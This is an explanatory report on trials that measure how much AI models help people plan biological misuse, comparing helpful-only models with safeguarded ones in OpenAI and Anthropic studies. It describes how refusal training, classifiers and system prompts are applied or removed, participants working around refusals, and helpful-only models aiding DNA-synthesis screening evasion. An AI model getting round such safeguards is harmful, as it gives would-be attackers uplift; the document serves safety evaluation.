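# Helpful-only and safeguarded models in trials of AI misuse uplift

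## What an uplift trial measures and what safeguards do to a model

An uplift trial measures how much access to an AI model changes people's performance at a task. One group, the AI arm, can use the model, usually alongside the internet. A comparison group, the control arm, usually has the internet but no AI tools. Economists and software researchers use this design to study productivity. AI developers and biosecurity researchers use it to find out whether a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, would help someone make a biological weapon.

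The result of an uplift trial depends on which version of the model the participants get. The version on sale declines some requests, but developers can also make versions that decline almost none.

"Uplift" has no settled meaning. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND has applied it to any gain in human performance from AI, the UK AI Safety Institute has tied it to harmful use by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for changes between model versions. Here it means the difference in task performance between people with the model and people without it, which can be zero or negative.

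### From recruitment to scoring

In a hypothetical trial, organisers ask 100 volunteers who have never worked in a laboratory to each write a plan for a standard, harmless laboratory procedure. A computer randomly assigns 50 of them to the AI arm, which gets a chatbot, and 50 to the control arm, which doesn't. Everyone gets one day, the same instructions and the same pay. Biologists then mark the plans against a checklist without knowing who had the chatbot. In the control arm 10 of the 50 plans would work (20%), and in the AI arm 30 would (60%). Because the assignment was random, the organisers can treat the 40-percentage-point gap as an estimate of the chatbot's effect.

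Real trials follow this outline, but every step is harder. The pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) is a simple example. People with no laboratory experience attempted a complex but common procedure, some with OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet, others with only the internet.

Uplift trials can't recruit real attackers, so they have to use substitutes. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, warn that convenient substitutes can mislead because an AI company's employees, for example, may be more technically able than many real attackers. Sample size is also a problem. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. The studies they discussed had between fewer than 20 and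 nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Results can also depend on how well participants use chatbots. One interviewee expected little uplift in a person who had never used one, and possibly quite a lot in the same person six months later. Some organisers therefore train participants first. McCaslin and colleagues suggest training both arms, since training only the AI arm could also teach its participants some biology and inflate the measured difference between the arms.

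It is hard to keep the control group from using AI. Search engines now include AI answers, and participants can open a chatbot at home, whereas the control group in a drug trial has no easy way to get the drug. Organisers lend out restricted laptops, block sites, or offer an amnesty at the end so that people who cheated will admit it.

The task in an uplift trial is always a stand-in for real misuse. For safety, organisers may use a harmless organism instead of a dangerous one, or ask for a written plan instead of laboratory work. They must also choose one of many routes to the goal, and one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees cautioned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others.

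Participants know whether they have a chatbot, and their expectations of it can affect how they work. Graders do not need to know who had one, and withholding this from them ("blinding" them) stops their opinions of AI from affecting the marks. Some trials record pass or fail, while others give each participant a percentage score on a rubric and compare the groups' averages.

### The layers between a model and the product

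Between a model that answers everything and the product that a customer uses, developers add several layers of protection.

Refusal training changes the model itself so that it declines harmful requests. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI traditionally taught its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. They argue that this approach suits biology badly, because a general answer can be safe when a detailed one is not. They instead train the model to keep its output safe, which can mean giving a general answer. This complicates uplift trials because a participant may get less help without ever seeing a refusal. McCaslin and colleagues list harmless but unhelpful answers, along with refusals, as ways safeguards can lower the AI arm's performance.

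System instructions are text that the company running the product places ahead of the user's conversation. According to xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025), the model refused far more harmful requests when these instructions included the refusal policy.

Safety classifiers are separate systems that screen requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) described classifiers that blocked only a narrow class of information. Later classifiers block more. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that those on Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, block most biology research tasks, and that Anthropic serves an answer from another model, Opus 5, instead. Someone using Fable in an uplift trial would therefore be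 working with two models, and might get most of the biology from the less capable one.

The safeguards a user gets depend on account checks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable. Mythos has more permissive safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic gives only vetted people and organisations direct access to it.

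Monitoring works on a longer timescale. Staff look for signs of misuse across the platform and can act against an account. A trial that lasts a day or two and uses accounts the organisers set up will probably not capture any of this.

All of these settings change over time. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests blocked on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% after its release, while still blocking work such as virology and toxicology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. Refusals can also increase during a study. A cybersecurity researcher told Paskov and colleagues that what was nominally the same model had begun to refuse much more than when the team designed its experiment. A score for "the public version" therefore applies only to a particular date, product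 and type of account.

### How a developer comes to have a helpful-only model

A helpful-only model follows instructions but lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Outsiders cannot normally get one from a company that keeps its models on its own servers, so a trial that uses one needs the developer's cooperation. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training can turn a safety-trained model into a helpful-only one with its capability largely intact. The researchers treat a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 as a rough upper bound on what a determined user could get from the public version.

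A safeguarded model can outperform its helpful-only version. McCaslin and colleagues point to two chemical and biological tests in which OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them, which suggests that the extra training used to remove safeguards can reduce a model's ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports the same pattern on a virology task, where the final safety-trained models beat the helpful-only variants. Some developers also try to remove hazardous knowledge from the model altogether, so a helpful-only version that never refuses may still not know the answer.

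Elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance, also matters. In an uplift trial, participants do much of this work themselves, and several practitioners whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed said that people in the AI arm use the model less than researchers expect. Removing the model's refusals does not fix this underuse.

### Three configurations

Trials have used models in three states.

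| Configuration | Refusal training | Safety classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | absent or removed | off |
| Classifier-off | may remain | off |
| Safeguarded | in place | on, if the product has them |

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows all three on a single model, though its tests involved no human participants. Before release, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. One was the launch candidate, which still had its learned refusals, and the other was "railfree", SecureBio's term for a helpful-only model. The railfree version set a new high score on a task that involved getting past the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. The launch candidate refused the task outright, even though the filters were off. After the limited release, SecureBio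 tested the safeguards and found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones correctly.

Switching off the classifiers does not produce a helpful-only model, and on some tasks it may change nothing because the model itself would still refuse. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a benchmark study without human participants, separates the provider's own refusals from controls added later, because a later control cannot undo a refusal.

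Developers' reports often don't make clear whether a trial used a helpful-only model or a deployed model with its classifiers off. For its trial with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic says only that the AI arm had Claude "with safeguards removed". This more likely means a helpful-only model, because the same document says the company uses one in uplift studies "when available". But the document also says that results come from the final, deployed model unless otherwise specified, and the phrase could also describe that model with its classifiers off. Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes both kinds of test more clearly. For some tests, the company ran the model "without the additional safeguards we apply in production", and the model still refused some malicious requests. For another, it used a "helpful-only variant with reduced safety training", which suggests that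 some safety training remained.

### Three scores and the differences between them

Three letters keep the comparisons straight. C is the success rate of the control arm, H the success rate of people with a helpful-only model, and S the success rate of people with the safeguarded one. Where a trial awards rubric marks, average scores take the place of success rates. Three differences follow:

- H − C is the pre-mitigation uplift: what the model adds without its safeguards.
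- S − C is the post-mitigation uplift: what it adds with them in place.
- H − S is the safeguard effect: how much of the help the safeguards take away.

Suppose the 60% in the invented trial came from people with a helpful-only model. The organisers add a third group of 50 people with the public version, and this group produces 15 workable plans, or 30%. With C at 20%, the pre-mitigation uplift is 40 points, the post-mitigation uplift is 10 points, and the safeguard effect is 30 points. A group with a classifier-off model would normally score between 30% and 60%, and its score would be neither H nor S.

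Any of these differences can be negative. S can fall below C if participants lose time trying to persuade a chatbot that refuses to help, and S can exceed H if the training that removed the refusals also damaged the model. The groups also need to be closely matched. If H comes from one trial and S from another, with different tasks, graders and recruits, the difference between them mixes the effect of the safeguards with the effects of everything else that changed.

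### Percentage points and ratios

Researchers report uplift as either a difference or a ratio between the groups' scores, and the same data can look large in one form and modest in the other. In Anthropic's trial with Claude Opus 4, the control group averaged 25% on the rubric and the AI arm averaged 63%. The difference is 38 percentage points, but Anthropic reported the uplift as a ratio, 2.53 times.

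Because no one can score above 100%, the largest possible uplift ratio is 1/C, where C is the control group's average score. That is ten times if the control group scores 10%, four times at 25%, and two times at 50%. Anthropic had judged that an uplift of five times or more would create significant additional risk, but with its control group at 25%, a perfect score from every participant in the AI arm would have given only four times. The company also named an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two groups' scores, it was also impossible to reach, because the largest possible difference was 0.75.

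Very low control scores cause the opposite problem. An increase from 1% to 4% is a fourfold uplift but only three percentage points. In a control group of 100, one more success would halve the ratio.

A difference in points is also limited when the control group does well, because the group with the model can't do much better. In a laboratory pilot that Anthropic ran in 2024, with eight participants and fairly basic procedures, everyone did surprisingly well, including the people who had only the internet. The company saw no evidence of uplift, but with the internet-only participants doing so well, the pilot could not have shown much.

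Expressing uplift in points has one practical advantage for studying safeguards, because subtracting the post-mitigation uplift from the pre-mitigation uplift cancels C and leaves H − S.

### What a single arm can measure

A single trial arm cannot measure both H and S, because its participants all use the same configuration of the model. Researchers often do not report whether they measured H or S.

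Researchers can easily fix the second problem by stating which models the AI arm had and whether their safeguards were on, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend. Fixing the first costs money because each additional configuration needs its own group of participants. A developer that wants risk estimates both with and without safeguards for a release decision has to pay for two groups or infer one estimate from the other. OpenAI's early trial with GPT-4 used models with and without safeguards.

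## OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, which used both kinds of model

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 100 participants, the largest human study of AI and biological-risk information that OpenAI knew of at the time. OpenAI wanted a "tripwire", a test that would show when a model gave people meaningfully better access to information about biological threats than the internet does. In the AI arm, experts used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse, and students used the standard version, which did. The trial therefore produced one uplift figure for each kind of model, each from a different group of people.

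### Participants, tasks and scoring

Fifty of the participants had a PhD in biology and professional laboratory experience. The other fifty were "student-level", with at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each cohort to the internet alone and half to the internet plus GPT-4, making four groups of 25. Participants with GPT-4 did not have to use it, and a few chose not to.

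The study divided the making of a biological weapon into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote one task for each stage. Participants attempted all five tasks in random order, in a supervised session of up to five hours. They answered in writing and did no laboratory work.

An expert from Gryphon scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it included the key steps), completeness (whether it included the practical details those steps need) and innovation. A second expert confirmed the scores, and then a model checked them. The human graders did not know who had used GPT-4. The researchers also recorded how long each task took and how hard participants found it.

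A participant who missed an early step got no accuracy points for later steps in that part of the task. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that someone who made one early mistake but got everything else right could score much the same as someone who had found nothing. If a safeguarded model's refusal left a student without an early step, the student could also lose far more points than from the same refusal near the end.

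### Why the experts got a different model

The students' model was equivalent to gpt-4-0613, a fixed version of GPT-4 that OpenAI offered to software developers. The experts' "research-only" version answered risky biology questions directly. It was a helpful-only model as this report uses the term, though OpenAI does not describe how it was made. OpenAI also does not mention whether a separate safety classifier screened the students' conversations. Neither version could browse the web or use other tools.

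OpenAI gave two reasons for using the research-only version. It wanted to see the full range of what GPT-4 could do, and refusals would have hidden some of it. It was also worried that the experts were less used to chatbots and so might be worse at getting past refusals, which they wouldn't have to do with the research-only version. Around half of the students used a language model every day, while very few of the experts did.

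The first reason also applies to students. If OpenAI wanted to know the most that GPT-4 could do for someone, it should have wanted to know this for novices too. The second reason was weaker than the company had feared, since it found no effect of earlier chatbot use on average accuracy, although the groups were too small for this to be conclusive. All participants had also received training in using language models, including common workarounds. OpenAI withheld the research-only version from the students for security reasons, because it considered the model too sensitive to give to anyone outside the vetted expert cohort.

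### Small gains and a dispute over the statistics

With GPT-4, average scores rose by these amounts over the internet-only groups:

| Cohort and model | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, research-only GPT-4 | +0.88 | +0.82 |
| Students, standard GPT-4 | +0.25 | +0.41 |

On two of the five tasks, magnification and formulation, students with GPT-4 did about as well as experts who had only the internet. OpenAI found no clear change in innovation, time taken or perceived difficulty. It concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy and that the gains were too small to be conclusive.

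To check whether chance could explain the gains, the researchers ran a one-sided t-test for each measure, task and cohort. A one-sided test detects only improvement, so it would have missed a group that did worse with the model, which is a real possibility when the model refuses. Running many tests also produces false positives. With five measures, five tasks and two cohorts, there are 50 comparisons, and about 2.5 would be expected to pass the usual p-value threshold of 0.05 even if GPT-4 had no effect. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, so correcting for all 50 would lower it to 0.001.

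None of the differences passed OpenAI's corrected threshold, and a second, rank-based test gave the same result. But OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested only that measure and so had not needed the correction. The footnote follows a sentence about both cohorts, and OpenAI does not specify which one it means.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, thought the correction was a mistake. Bonferroni, he argued, is for researchers who try out a great many comparisons with no clear hypothesis and report whichever one looks interesting. OpenAI had one obvious question, whether a language model makes people more accurate, and a single test would have answered it. In his view the company had, probably by accident, understated a result that should have worried people. (He also complained that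 OpenAI had not named its statistical test, but the appendix does name it.)

Marcus's argument is stronger, because a single test of total accuracy fits the trial's purpose much better than dozens of tests on groups of 25. But that test is fully convincing only if the researchers commit to it before they see the data, and OpenAI doesn't mention having done so. Marcus asked for a repeat with more experts and one test registered in advance.

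Whichever test is right, the result offered little reassurance. OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 participants it could detect only very large effects, and that missing a real danger here may do far more harm than a false alarm. A gain that fails a significance test in a small trial could still be real, and larger than the measured average. The average gains of 0.88 and 0.25 therefore do not establish the upper limit that "at most a mild uplift" implies.

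The researchers also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, a level they considered more worrying. For almost every question, more people reached it with GPT-4 than without, but again the differences were not significant. Marcus picked out the formulation task, where 1 of 25 experts reached that level with the internet alone and 4 of 25 with GPT-4. That is a fourfold increase, or 12 percentage points, but a difference of three people. If the same five experts would have succeeded with or without GPT-4, random assignment would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

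Marcus also calculated that, if each task were a coin flip, the experts with the model would have only a 1 in 32 chance of doing better on all five, as they did. But the results aren't independent, because the same 50 experts did every task. If the group with the model happened to get slightly better biologists, it would tend to do better on all five.

### Why 0.88 minus 0.25 is not the effect of refusals

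Marcus also concluded from the results that non-experts were not much to worry about, while experts "really do seem to be helped". He attributed the difference between the cohorts to expertise and did not consider that the experts had a model without refusals. It would also be a mistake to subtract 0.25 from 0.88 and conclude that the safeguards removed 0.63 points of help, since the cohorts differed in expertise too.

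Neither reading works, because the trial filled only two of the four cells that the comparison needs:

| Accuracy gain over the internet alone | Research-only GPT-4 | Standard GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | +0.88 | not tested |
| Students | not tested | +0.25 |

Let x be the gain that experts would have made with the standard version. The gap between the cohorts then splits into two parts:

0.88 − 0.25 = (0.88 − x) + (x − 0.25)

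The first bracket is the safeguard effect for experts. The second is the effect of being an expert instead of a student, plus the effect of any other differences between the cohorts. The trial measured their sum, 0.63, but did not measure x. The refusals account for none of the gap if x was 0.88 and all of it if x was 0.25. If x was 0.60, they account for 0.28 points and the cohort differences for 0.35.

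It's hard even to guess x from general principles. Experts may get more out of any chatbot because they know what to ask, and OpenAI did notice that experts asked more detailed questions. But they may also get less out of it, because they can already find and understand the papers.

The experts and students worked in different settings as well as with different models. All of the experts, including those with only the internet, worked at a secure site where an in-person proctor watched their screens. OpenAI describes no such monitoring of the students. Students in the control arm were told that using any AI tool would disqualify them, but this is weaker protection than a proctor. If some had used one unnoticed, the control score would have risen and the students' uplift would have looked smaller than it was. There is no evidence that this happened, but the possibility is another reason the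 two gains are not comparable.

The students were also not very typical. Their median age was 25, and they were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, so the company declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the cohorts.

The 0.63 gap between the two uplifts is also more affected by chance than the uplifts themselves (0.88 and 0.25), which were already uncertain. If scores vary equally in all four groups, the gap's standard error is √2 (about 1.4) times that of either uplift.

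To isolate the effect of the safeguards, OpenAI would have had to randomise people from the same cohort, in the same setting, to three groups: the internet alone, the internet plus standard GPT-4, and the internet plus research-only GPT-4. The difference between the last two groups is H − S. Splitting the 50 experts three ways would have left 16 or 17 in each group, and the trial was already too small. Doing the same with students would have shown whether refusals hindered novices more than experts, but OpenAI would have had to give students the research-only model, which it had decided not to do.

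The 0.88 figure is an estimate of pre-mitigation uplift for experts, and the 0.25 figure is an estimate of post-mitigation uplift for students. The trial did not measure pre-mitigation uplift for students, or uplift for experts using the public version. OpenAI warned that people using public models would not necessarily see the experts' gain. It also suggested the research-only version as one possible reason it had found some uplift when RAND, in a separate trial, had not.

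Other people's summaries of the study omit the distinction. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the evidence, lists the result as no statistically significant uplift and the model only as "GPT-4".

### How often the students met refusals

OpenAI counted refusals in two ways. A search for typical refusal wording flagged 30 of the students' conversations (about 10%) and 3 of the experts' (about 1%). GPT-4, when asked to look for refusals and errors, flagged 28 responses in the student group and 17 in the expert group. Both counts include some technical errors, such as dropped connections, which looked similar to refusals in the logs.

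Students met ten times as many refusals as experts by the first count, but fewer than twice as many by the second. OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy, which may be partly because one method counted conversations and the other counted responses. Seventeen is also a strangely high number for a model that was supposed to answer everything. Some of the 17 were probably connection errors, some may have been classifier mistakes, and the research-only model may occasionally have declined.

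The word search found no refusals in roughly nine in ten student conversations. The safeguards may still have mattered, because this count doesn't show whether the refusals came at the steps worth the most points. It also leaves out vague answers, and questions that students never asked because they expected a refusal.

OpenAI reported that students with the standard version spent "a non-trivial amount of time" trying to work around its safety mechanisms, and listed this among the study's limitations. It didn't report how much time they spent or how often they succeeded. The lost time probably didn't stop many of them from finishing. The median student took 3.16 of the five hours available, compared with 3.03 for the median expert, and only 2 of the 100 participants ran out of time. If the refusals lowered the students' scores, it is more likely because students gave up on a point and wrote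 a less detailed answer.

### The research-only model also wrote differently

Even a properly matched comparison of the two versions would have measured other differences besides refusals. OpenAI read a sample of ten responses from each cohort's AI arm and found differences unrelated to safety. The research-only version wrote longer lists, with 18 items against 10 in one example, and included more statistics. It also cited sources with web addresses, some of them invented, while the standard version often declined to give any.

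Differences like these could raise or lower the scores. A participant who copies from an 18-item list will tend to include more of the details that earn points for completeness, whether or not the participant understands them. OpenAI raised a similar concern about both cohorts. Language models write at length, while people searching the web don't always write down everything they find, so some of the gain in completeness may only reflect longer answers. Invented sources, on the other hand, could lower scores by wasting the time of participants who try to look them up.

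H − S, the difference in results between a helpful-only and a safeguarded group, measures the effect of swapping one model for another. It equals the effect of refusals only if the models are otherwise the same, and these two differed in other ways. Ten responses per cohort are too few to show how much those differences affected the results.

### What it took to let people use a model that didn't refuse

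Some security measures applied to all participants, because the tasks were sensitive with or without a chatbot. All 100 were US citizens or permanent residents who had passed a criminal background check. They signed non-disclosure agreements and took training on confidentiality and on research that can be used for harm. Each task concerned a different agent and process, so that nobody could combine the five answers into a plan for one weapon. OpenAI also deliberately limited the number of participants, because each would learn something about making biological threats, even though the trial's main weakness was its small size.

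OpenAI made the research-only model available only to the expert cohort, and only while the experiment was running. The experts worked at a secure facility where staff monitored them in person and took away their phones. Both versions of GPT-4 ran on firewalled servers in a restricted part of OpenAI's systems, which participants reached over an encrypted connection. OpenAI took particular care to limit access to the research-only version, including among its own staff.

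For security reasons, OpenAI set a five-hour limit and switched off browsing and other tools. A real attacker would face neither restriction, and OpenAI acknowledged that tools could have made GPT-4 noticeably more useful. The experts had a model without refusals, but not the most capable setup OpenAI could have given them, so the 0.88 result is not a worst case.

The trial was expensive, and OpenAI found that most of the cost came from security and from the number of participants and hours required. Walsh noted that the company paid its experts $100 an hour. He also noted that a company testing its own model has an apparent conflict of interest, but that funding a university or non-profit to do the testing instead would not give it access to a modified model like the one in this trial.

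### OpenAI's later tests with people

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (August 2024) reports a trial in which the company randomly assigned both experts and novices to get help from the internet, GPT-4o, or a research-only GPT-4o specially trained to respond without refusals. As in the GPT-4 study, the questions came from work with Gryphon Scientific and covered the same five stages. In principle, this design gives C, S and H for each cohort, including the two cells missing from the January study.

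In practice, it is hard to learn much from the trial. OpenAI presents the pass rates only in a chart, and the accompanying text doesn't give the size of the safeguard effect, group sizes, significance tests or refusal counts. It is unclear whether the people with GPT-4o could also use the internet. If they couldn't, the comparison with the control arm shows whether GPT-4o is a better source than the internet, not how much it adds to the internet. This problem wouldn't affect the comparison between the two GPT-4o groups, as long as both had the same access. OpenAI rated the biological risk from GPT-4o as low.

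OpenAI also turned questions of this kind into an automated test with no human participants. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked helpful-only versions of its own models long-form questions on the five stages and had another model grade the answers. It also tested three competing models, using workarounds to get past their refusals, but ran them without browsing while its own models had browsing on. The comparison between companies therefore reflects differences in the setup as well as in the models. The test also does not show what a person would have managed to do with the answers.

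OpenAI has also continued to have experts judge its models. For o1, biosecurity and chemistry experts from Signature Science designed scenarios for new chemical and biological threats and judged how much a version without its safeguards helped. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of a similar exercise with GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. Two leading experts in pandemic science used a "railfree" version, under strict security, to see whether simple, open-ended prompts would draw out dangerous ideas. They judged the model weak at this. OpenAI's account mentions no control group, so the exercise provides expert opinion, not a measurement of uplift.

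SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) does compare safeguard settings on a single underlying model, though again without human participants. An early version with its biological classifiers switched off rarely refused to help with evading DNA-synthesis screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request, also with the classifiers off. If an uplift trial had used "GPT-6.2 Astra with classifiers off", its result on a task like this could have depended on which version the participants used.

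Other organisations have also run human trials with OpenAI's models. Participants in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* used ChatGPT o1. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a laboratory trial in which novices had access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with no safety classifiers enabled.

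## Anthropic's trials with safeguards removed

OpenAI would not give students a version of GPT-4 that answered everything, so its 2024 trial did not show how much such a model would help a non-expert. In a trial reported in 2025, Anthropic let novices from outside the company use Claude with its safeguards removed and measured how much better they could plan the acquisition of a biological weapon. Anthropic said it is important, in limited cases, to give trusted parties the unsafeguarded version because this allows a more accurate assessment of the technology's maximum capabilities.

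That reasoning leads to an estimate of pre-mitigation uplift, H − C. In the trials below, wherever Anthropic states the configuration, participants had a model without safeguards and no group used the public version for comparison. We therefore can't estimate S or the safeguard effect from these trials.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

The table covers Anthropic's human trials from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, to Claude Mythos 5.2, which the company announced on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The first three rows come from the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The next four come from the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic did not offer to the general public. The last two come from passages of the Mythos 5.2 system card that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. A dash means that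 the row's source does not give the detail.

| Model and task | People with the model | Time | Control | Graders | Result | Wording on configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acquisition plan | — | — | — | Deloitte | uplift of 1.53 times | — |
| Claude Sonnet 4, acquisition plan | 8–10 | up to 2 days | 8–10 people, basic internet | Deloitte | uplift of 1.70 times | "with safeguards removed"; "an earlier snapshot" |
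| Claude Opus 4, acquisition plan | 8–10 | up to 2 days | same group | Deloitte | uplift of 2.53 times | "with safeguards removed" |
| Claude Opus 4.5, virology protocol | 10 | 16 hours within 4 days | 11 people | — | 5.6 critical failures out of 18 | — |
| Claude Opus 4.6, virology protocol | 10 | 16 hours within 3 days | 6 people, internet only | — | 6.6 critical failures out of 18 | — |
| Claude Mythos Preview, virology protocol | 12 | 16 hours within 3 days | same 6 people | — | 4.3 critical failures out of 18 | "h-only" |
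| Claude Mythos Preview, catastrophic scenario | 10 | up to 16 hours | — | several outside experts | no plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed | "helpful-only version obtained from an earlier snapshot" |
| Claude Opus 5.5, scenario | — | — | — | — | 8.4 working days to reproduce the work without the model | — |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, two scenarios | 16 in each | 16 hours | — | — | 15 working days to reproduce the work without the model | — |

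Five of the nine rows don't include the model's configuration, so an apparent improvement from one model to the next could come partly from a change in safeguards. The unit also changes twice, from a ratio of scores to a count of errors to an estimate of time saved, so the rows don't form a single trend.

The figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet also needs a caveat, because Anthropic ran that trial in an earlier round of testing and Deloitte, the consultancy that graded it, has since updated its rubric. The uplift was 1.53 times under the new rubric.

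### The Opus 4 acquisition trial

For the trial with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic hired participants through SepalAI and Mercor, two companies that supply people for AI training and testing. It asked them to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon, as a hypothetical adversary might. One group had only basic internet resources. A second group also had Opus 4, and a third had Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time. Deloitte's rubric covered the key steps in acquiring a weapon.

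People in the two AI arms used Claude through Claude.ai, the website that ordinary customers use. They could turn on a research tool and extended thinking, in which the model reasons for longer before answering. OpenAI had switched off browsing for its experts, so Anthropic's participants had more realistic tools. But they got no guidance on using them, whereas OpenAI had trained all of its participants. If some people used Claude badly, the trial would have underestimated what a practised user could get from it.

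Claude "with safeguards removed" was probably a helpful-only model, since the card elsewhere defines that term in almost the same words. A model that still refused requests would also have made it hard to find the technology's maximum capabilities.

The control group averaged 25% ± 13% on the rubric, the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11%, and the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%. The two ratios in the table are each AI group's average divided by the control group's, apart from small rounding differences. Every participant made at least one error that counted as a critical failure. Anthropic later reported that participants with the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer of these errors than the control group.

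### How so small a trial led to stricter protections

Besides its five-times threshold for significant added risk, Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the highest uplift that would keep risk at acceptable levels. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 times, which Anthropic decided was too close to that limit to rule out the need for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stricter set of protections.

The decision makes sense once the uncertainty is taken into account, though Anthropic doesn't define its "±" symbol. It could be a 95% margin of error on each average, or the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual scores spread. A rough range for the ratio is possible under either reading. On the first, the relative uncertainties of the two averages combine as

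√((13/63)² + (13/25)²) ≈ 0.56

and the range runs from 2.52 ÷ e^0.56 to 2.52 × e^0.56, or about 1.4 to 4.4. On the second reading, with nine people in each group, the 0.56 shrinks to about 0.40 and the range narrows. The same calculation works for Sonnet 4.

| Meaning of "±" | Range for Opus 4's uplift | Range for Sonnet 4's uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of error on the average | 1.4 to 4.4 times | 0.9 to 3.0 times |
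| Standard deviation of individual scores | 1.7 to 3.7 times | 1.1 to 2.5 times |

Both ranges for Opus 4 include the limit of 2.8. If one person in a nine-person control group had scored about 23 points lower, the ratio would have exceeded that limit. A trial of this size cannot distinguish 2.53 from 2.8, so Anthropic was right not to treat 2.53 as a pass.

Anthropic concluded from the results that Sonnet 4 did not meet the ASL-3 bar, but whether they support that conclusion depends on the meaning of "±", which the card does not define. If it is a standard deviation, the conclusion holds. If it is a margin of error, the trial could not rule out an uplift above 2.8 times for Sonnet 4 either.

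Small trials can support a precautionary decision because imprecise results make it harder to rule out a dangerous level of uplift, which is what Anthropic was trying to do. If a company required proof of danger before adding protections, the same imprecision would make those protections harder to justify. Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action", and said it had not yet determined that the model had crossed the capability threshold requiring those protections.

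The trial was also only one part of the evidence. In automated tests, where models worked alone through two long virology tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72, and Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635. Anthropic treated anything above 0.80 as a sign that a model needed ASL-3 and anything below 0.50 as reassuring. After probing the models for three days, biosecurity specialists at Deloitte reported substantially increased risk in parts of the pathway for Opus 4 but not for Sonnet 4. But Opus 4 beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below Anthropic's threshold for concern of 27. The company's testing team put the evidence in a report, a second internal team criticised it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy, made the decision.

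Deloitte helped produce much of this evidence. It graded the trial, questioned the models, wrote the 33 questions and helped develop the virology tasks. An outside grader is better than an internal one, but if Deloitte's staff misjudged which steps matter most, several results that appear to confirm one another could share the same mistake.

The trial also used a model that answers everything, but even without ASL-3, Anthropic would have released Opus 4 with its ordinary refusal training, as it did with Sonnet 4. The 2.53-fold figure therefore overstates the uplift from an ordinary release, unless users could easily get past the refusals, which the trial didn't test.

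Anthropic tested the safeguards separately, with tens of thousands of single prompts that clearly broke its rules. Opus 4 gave harmless responses to 98.43% of them, and the ASL-3 safeguards blocked every harmful response when the company reran the biology prompts with them on. The test didn't include rephrasing a request or splitting it into parts, both of which a participant with two days to write a plan could do.

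### Can a written plan show anything about a weapon?

The main objection to the Opus 4 trial is that participants wrote plans but did not carry them out. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that are hard to put into words, such as recognising by eye when a reaction is ready for the next step. If novices always fail at this work, a better plan won't help them much.

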